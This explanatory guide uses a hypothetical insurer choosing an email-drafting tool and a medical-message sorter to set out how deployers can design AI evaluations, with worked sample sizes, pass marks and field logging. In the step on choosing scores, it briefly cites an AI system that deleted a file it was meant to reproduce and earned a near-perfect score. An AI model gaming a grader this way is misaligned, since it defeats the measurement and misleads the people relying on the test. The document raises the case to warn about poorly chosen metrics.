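Here the measure of success caused the gap, since the maintainers judged the same repairs that the tests had passed. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because human programmers can revise rejected work and METR's agents could not. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better. Still, a company that expected to use every repair that passed the tests would have badly underestimated the work left for its staff.

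The insurer can make the same mistake with a checklist. Suppose its automatic grader passes any reply that names the right form and quotes the right clause. A claims expert might refuse to send some of those replies because they are rude, or because they answer the question without correcting the customer's misunderstanding of a deadline. A's 93.3% would then accurately predict how often its replies pass the checklist but overestimate how often the insurer could send them unedited.

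## How should a deployer choose an evaluation procedure?

The insurer is considering two more products. One drafts emails between employees. The other reads about 10,000 customer messages a month and moves the urgent medical ones to the front of a nurse's queue. The same nine steps lead to a small, cheap evaluation of the email tool and a much larger one of the sorter. The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. For instance, the insurer can't work out how many messages to test until it has set a pass mark.

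### 1. Name the decision and who bears the errors

The insurer should first write down what it will do with the result. It could buy the sorter, run it while staff still read everything, or keep its present arrangements. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) also ask, in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, whether the result alone will determine the decision or go to experts who weigh it with other evidence. If the result alone determines the decision, it needs a clear pass mark, while experts can also use partial scores and records of the system's errors.

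Gekker and colleagues wrote their advice for tests of dangerous abilities, but much of it applies to ordinary purchases. For example, they distinguish between a system's total risk and the risk it adds to what would happen anyway. If the insurer's staff currently overlook 5% of urgent messages when they skim the queue, a sorter that misses 2% is an improvement, even though that rate sounds alarming on its own.

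An employee who gets a bad draft sees the problem and rewrites it, but a customer whose urgent message waits until morning suffers all the harm from the error and may never learn why it happened. If the insurer skips this step, its evaluators will probably test whatever is easiest to test, and its managers may undercount errors that harm other people.

### 2. Describe the setting and the task mix

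Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose specifying the deployment context before anyone picks a metric. Evaluators talk to the people who will use the system, be accountable for it or be affected by it. They then write a "Context Brief" that covers the workflow, the pressures on staff, how the system might change what people do, and any open questions.

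The brief's hypothetical example is a rail company with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank job applicants. Its recruiters are short of time and have started to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. Testing the ranking alone wouldn't reveal this, so the brief includes questions about how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records the overrides.

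The sorter could change staff behaviour in a similar way. Today, staff who overlook an urgent message find it about four hours later, when they work through the queue. Once they have a sorter, they may leave the "not urgent" pile for the next day, and a missed message would then wait 20 hours. Staff now overlook 25 of the 500 urgent messages a month, which adds up to 100 hours of delay. A sorter that missed only ten would cause 200 hours of delay if each waited 20 hours.

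Evaluators who skip this step may credit or blame the model for effects of the workflow, according to Holmes and colleagues. They may also rely on measures that look rigorous but have little to do with what happens to people. Without a count of the messages in each class, they can't weight an average correctly.

Language models can help summarise policies and logs, but Holmes and colleagues say that evaluators usually have to talk to staff to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure. The method also needs skilled interviewers and decent records, and Holmes and colleagues have not yet applied it in a real deployment.

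### 3. Fix the exact system under test

Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* shows why component scores aren't enough to evaluate a system. Its example is the PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is nearby. The glasses combined a leading model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had scored above 90% in earlier tests. Together, the two models recognised only 10% of the people in a realistic dataset, in which people weren't always facing the camera.

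*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends accessing the system the same way its users will, with the same tools, filters and stored history. The test should also run in isolation, so that it can't send a real email or change a real claim.

The insurer should record the model version, the company hosting it, the instructions and the settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights. Without these records, the insurer may test one product and deploy another. If performance drops later, it also won't know whether the cause is the model or the insurer's own changes.

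### 4. Choose a result score tied to the outcome

For the sorter, the outcome that matters is whether an urgent message reaches the nurse in time, say within 30 minutes. A correctly labeled message can still reach the nurse too late if it is queued behind 40 false alarms. For the email tool, the outcome that matters is the time from starting an email to sending it, including corrections, because a fluent draft that takes five minutes to check may save no time.

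Which errors matter also depends on which ones the user can correct. Microsoft found that it didn't need to focus on cases where the PeopleLens failed to identify someone, because a child could respond to the feedback by looking up and giving the camera a better view. It was much more confusing when the system identified people who had already left. The system corrected single mistakes of this kind automatically, so one of the team's two most valuable metrics counted only false identifications that lasted three frames or more.

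A deployer should also grade some errors by severity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Overlooking a message about tonight's operation should count as a worse error than overlooking one about next week's.

A badly chosen score can reward the wrong behaviour. Gekker and colleagues cite an AI system that had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced nothing and got a nearly perfect score. The international network also advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate the grading, since evaluators who automate it tend to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

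### 5. Choose the aggregate and pass marks before seeing results

An insurer that waits for the results before deciding how to judge them can justify almost any choice. With systems A and B, a manager who liked A could have cited the average, and one who liked B could have cited the worst case. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds at the design stage, because disputes do far more damage once the results are in. A good threshold is convenient to measure, is clearly connected to the harm, and leaves experts little room to disagree about whether a system has crossed it. The international network considers going further and *preregistering* the evaluation best practice, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before testing starts.

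Singapore AISI suggests two ways for deployers without an absolute standard to set a pass mark. They can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, or they can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar system or human performance.

For the email tool, the insurer needs to know only the average time saved. Suppose a licence costs €20 a month, an employee's time costs €40 an hour, and a typical employee writes 60 internal emails a month. The tool pays for itself if it saves an average of half a minute per email. Since the insurer can cancel the licence at any time, it can reasonably rely on its best estimate, even if the confidence interval extends below half a minute.

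For the sorter, the insurer should set separate limits on missed urgent messages and false alarms. It might require strong evidence that the sorter misses fewer urgent messages than the 5% that staff overlook. If the nurse can handle about 1,500 messages a month, false alarms must stay below roughly 10% of the non-urgent messages.

### 6. Decide what access is needed

To evaluate the email tool, the insurer needs little more than a trial account and the supplier's terms on storing and reusing emails. For the sorter, it should also ask for confidence scores, a log of each decision, a list of known failures and notice of any change to the model. It should read the code that routes the messages to check that a message goes to staff if the sorter crashes or can't open an attachment.

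An insurer that doesn't decide what access to the model it needs until after signing the contract may find a serious failure and be unable to trace its cause. It could also make the opposite mistake of paying for access to weights that nobody on its staff can analyse.

### 7. Set the sample

For the email tool, 100 employees could each write two similar emails, one with the tool and one without, in random order. If the time saved varies between employees with a standard deviation of three minutes, the average time saved has a standard error of 0.3 minutes, which is small enough to distinguish a tool that saves a minute and a half per email from one that saves nothing.

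The sorter needs a larger test that includes many urgent messages, which are rare. Suppose the insurer tests it on 260 urgent messages and accepts it if it misses no more than seven. A sorter that misses 5% of urgent messages in the long run would have just under a 5% chance of passing, while one that misses 2% would pass about 85% of the time. Adding 300 non-urgent messages would let the insurer estimate the false-alarm rate to within about three percentage points.

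The insurer shouldn't collect the 260 urgent messages from those that staff marked as urgent, because that would exclude the ones staff overlooked, which are probably the hardest. Instead, an expert has to read about 5,200 unfiltered consecutive messages to find 260 urgent ones, which takes about 29 hours at 20 seconds per message.

If the insurer writes the sorter's instructions itself, it needs separate messages for trying them out. The international network calls mixing up the tuning and test sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says that absolute numbers usually matter more. Applied to the 260 urgent messages, this split would leave 52 to 78 for the final test. With 52, even a perfect score couldn't establish a miss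 rate below 5%. With 78, only a perfect score could, and a sorter that misses 2% of urgent messages would get a perfect score about a fifth of the time. The insurer should therefore first set aside all 260 for the final test, then tune on whatever other messages it can find.

### 8. Plan the field evidence

A laboratory test can't show whether employees send drafts without reading them or whether staff neglect the "not urgent" pile. The insurer needs records from actual use, and it has to decide before launch what to record.

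It is natural to log failures, but a count of failures means little without a count of *exposures*, the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Suppose the insurer installs the sorter in two offices. In the first month, one office reports 12 missed urgent messages and the other reports four. The first office received 600 urgent messages and the second 100, so the miss rates are 2% and 4%. (Four misses are too few to prove that the sorter does worse there, but the raw counts suggest the opposite.)

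To learn how well the sorter recognises urgent messages, the insurer also has to divide the misses by the number of urgent messages rather than by all messages. If the offices received 20,000 and 10,000 messages in total, the first has more misses per message, at 0.06% against 0.04%, but only because a larger share of its customers write about emergencies.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in automated driving. Companies testing automated cars in California had to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, the times when the automated system stopped driving. The companies had chosen different vehicles, routes and conditions, so these figures were not a sound basis for ranking them, though readers were tempted to use them that way. The federal crash reports don't include mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated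 from them alone, and several reports can describe the same crash.

A study of Waymo's cars came closer to a fair comparison. It compared crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver to benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison is fair only to the extent that both groups drove on similar roads, in similar places and under similar conditions. Waymo also supplied the mileage. Lin and colleagues point out that this is a wider problem, because the organisation that runs a system usually has the best data about it and also has an interest in the result. They recommend openness about definitions and methods, outside audits and independent replication where possible.

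Their proposed "evaluation contract" would state what a comparison is meant to measure, which exposures and conditions it covers, how the records were produced and who controls them. They haven't tested the proposal, but their advice to plan the logging before deployment is sound, because an organisation may be unable to reconstruct exposures it never recorded.

Missed messages are also hard to find. Suppose the sorter misses ten urgent messages in a month and correctly leaves 8,550 others in the ordinary queue. If staff check a random 500 messages from that queue, they will probably find none of the ten. Running the sorter alongside staff for a month before launch is more informative. Staff read every message as they do now, the sorter labels the same messages without affecting the queue, and an expert settles the disagreements. This gives the insurer about 500 urgent messages on which to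 test the sorter, though it won't reveal any that both the staff and the sorter miss.

### 9. State what change triggers a new test

Singapore AISI recommends keeping a set of test cases from before launch and deciding in advance how often to repeat the assessment and what should prompt action. Obvious triggers are a new model, new instructions, a new data source, or a change in the insurer's work, such as adding a web form or covering a different group of customers. Without a list of triggers, staff may keep citing a pass from an earlier version of the system.

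The insurer could apply the steps to the two products like this:

| | Drafting internal emails | Sorting urgent medical messages |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Average minutes saved per email | Miss rate on urgent messages and false-alarm rate on the rest, kept separate |
| Pass mark | At least half a minute saved | At most 7 misses in 260, and false alarms below 10% |
| Access | Trial account and data-storage terms | Also confidence scores, decision logs, known failures, notice of changes and the routing code |
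| Sample | 100 employees, two emails each | 260 urgent and 300 other messages, labelled by an expert |
| Field trial | Two weeks with volunteers, counting drafts offered, edited and sent unchanged | One month alongside staff who still read everything, then regular audits |
| New test | Quick check after a change of model | Full test after any change to the model, instructions or message channels |

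### What the published guidance adds

Two drafts from NIST cover some of the same topics. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced one of them, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff, including those at organisations that deploy AI, and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

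The other draft is the TEVV-Athlon framework from August, named after testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and builds an assessment from what NIST calls Events and Tools, which produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) thinks the framework should be useful to leaders who rely on checklists. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

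The six documents are most useful at different points in the procedure:

| Guidance | Most useful for | Leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes and colleagues | Finding out what matters in a workplace and which questions need field observation | The final choice of metrics and methods |
| Gekker and colleagues | Getting from a decision to a threshold | Everyday usefulness, since it concerns dangerous abilities |
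| Singapore AISI | Testing a complete system under realistic conditions | Sample sizes |
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | Running benchmarks and reporting the results | Other kinds of evaluation |
| NIST, TEVV-Athlon draft | Building a custom assessment from parts | The organisation's choice of objectives |
| International network | Keeping tuning and test items apart, recording versions, spotting cheating | Building new tests, testing agents, interpreting results |

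These sources mostly complement one another, but they give different advice to an organisation with little money. NIST says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. Singapore AISI regards public benchmarks as a starting point that often isn't sufficient for a complete system, and suggests that evaluators with few resources begin with a small, focused sample of test cases. Holmes and colleagues are more sceptical, and argue that easily available tools rarely address what organisations most want to know. Singapore's advice is better for the insurer. Testing the sorter on fifty of the insurer's own messages would give imprecise results, but it could reveal that the sorter can't read attachments, which a general knowledge benchmark would not.

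Singapore AISI says that evaluators who find an unacceptable failure should have it fixed and test again until it is resolved. But if they keep using the same items, those items become part of the tuning set, which the international network says must stay separate from the final test set. A supplier could fix the sorter's response to one message about chest pain and leave its response to similar messages unchanged. The insurer should rerun the failed message to check the repair, then test new messages to see whether it works more widely.

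Singapore AISI recommends a "suitable number" of cases in each category and the network recommends a power analysis, but neither gives a worked example. The network also leaves out studies of *uplift*, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The insurer wants to know this about the email tool. NIST has since drafted separate guidance on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

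### Is a tailored evaluation worth the trouble?

Someone could reasonably object that all this takes a lot of work, produces results that nobody can compare, and will be out of date when the next model appears. The first objection has some merit. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, points out that a useful evaluation involves writing tasks that reflect expert knowledge, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims.

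Whether the work is worthwhile depends on the stakes. An expert would need about 76 hours to find and label the sorter's test messages, including the initial reading and five minutes for each of the 560 messages. At €60 an hour, that is about €4,500. If each missed urgent message costs €100, as in the earlier example, a sorter that misses 5% costs €1,500 a month more than one that misses 2%. If the test leads the insurer to choose the better sorter, the savings therefore cover its cost in about three months.

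For the email tool, a firm with ten employees would spend €2,400 a year on licences, and should probably try the tool for a month and ask people whether they like it. A firm with 1,000 employees would spend €240,000 a year, so a test that takes 100 of them 20 minutes each would cost little by comparison.

A deployer that uses its own test loses the ability to compare its results with others'. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an unsolved problem for tests of complete systems, though developers in NIST's programme with hidden test data can compare their models with others on the same data and metrics. Regulators and developers need such comparisons, but the insurer only needs to compare the products it might buy, and it can do that with its own test. Standard tests also cover few jobs so far. A formal standard won't settle the choice of method soon either, because NIST, in its outline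 for one, doesn't expect to prescribe specific testing methods while AI and the methods themselves are changing so quickly.

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to estimate a test's shelf life when they design it, since many benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. A local test is easier to keep current. The insurer receives thousands of new messages every month and needs only to label some of them to replace old items. It can reuse most of its other work, such as the scoring rules, pass marks and testing software, for the next model.

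The insurer can also combine the two approaches, using public benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and its own test to choose from it. If ten products are available, it might use published results on reading comprehension and customer service to pick three, then run only those three on its own messages. The main risk is leaving a good product off the shortlist, as could have happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku on Roig's office tasks. The insurer can reduce this risk by using benchmarks close to its own work and by trying every affordable product on about 30 of its tuning messages before it drops any. Testing all ten products this way would give an expert only about 300 results to check.
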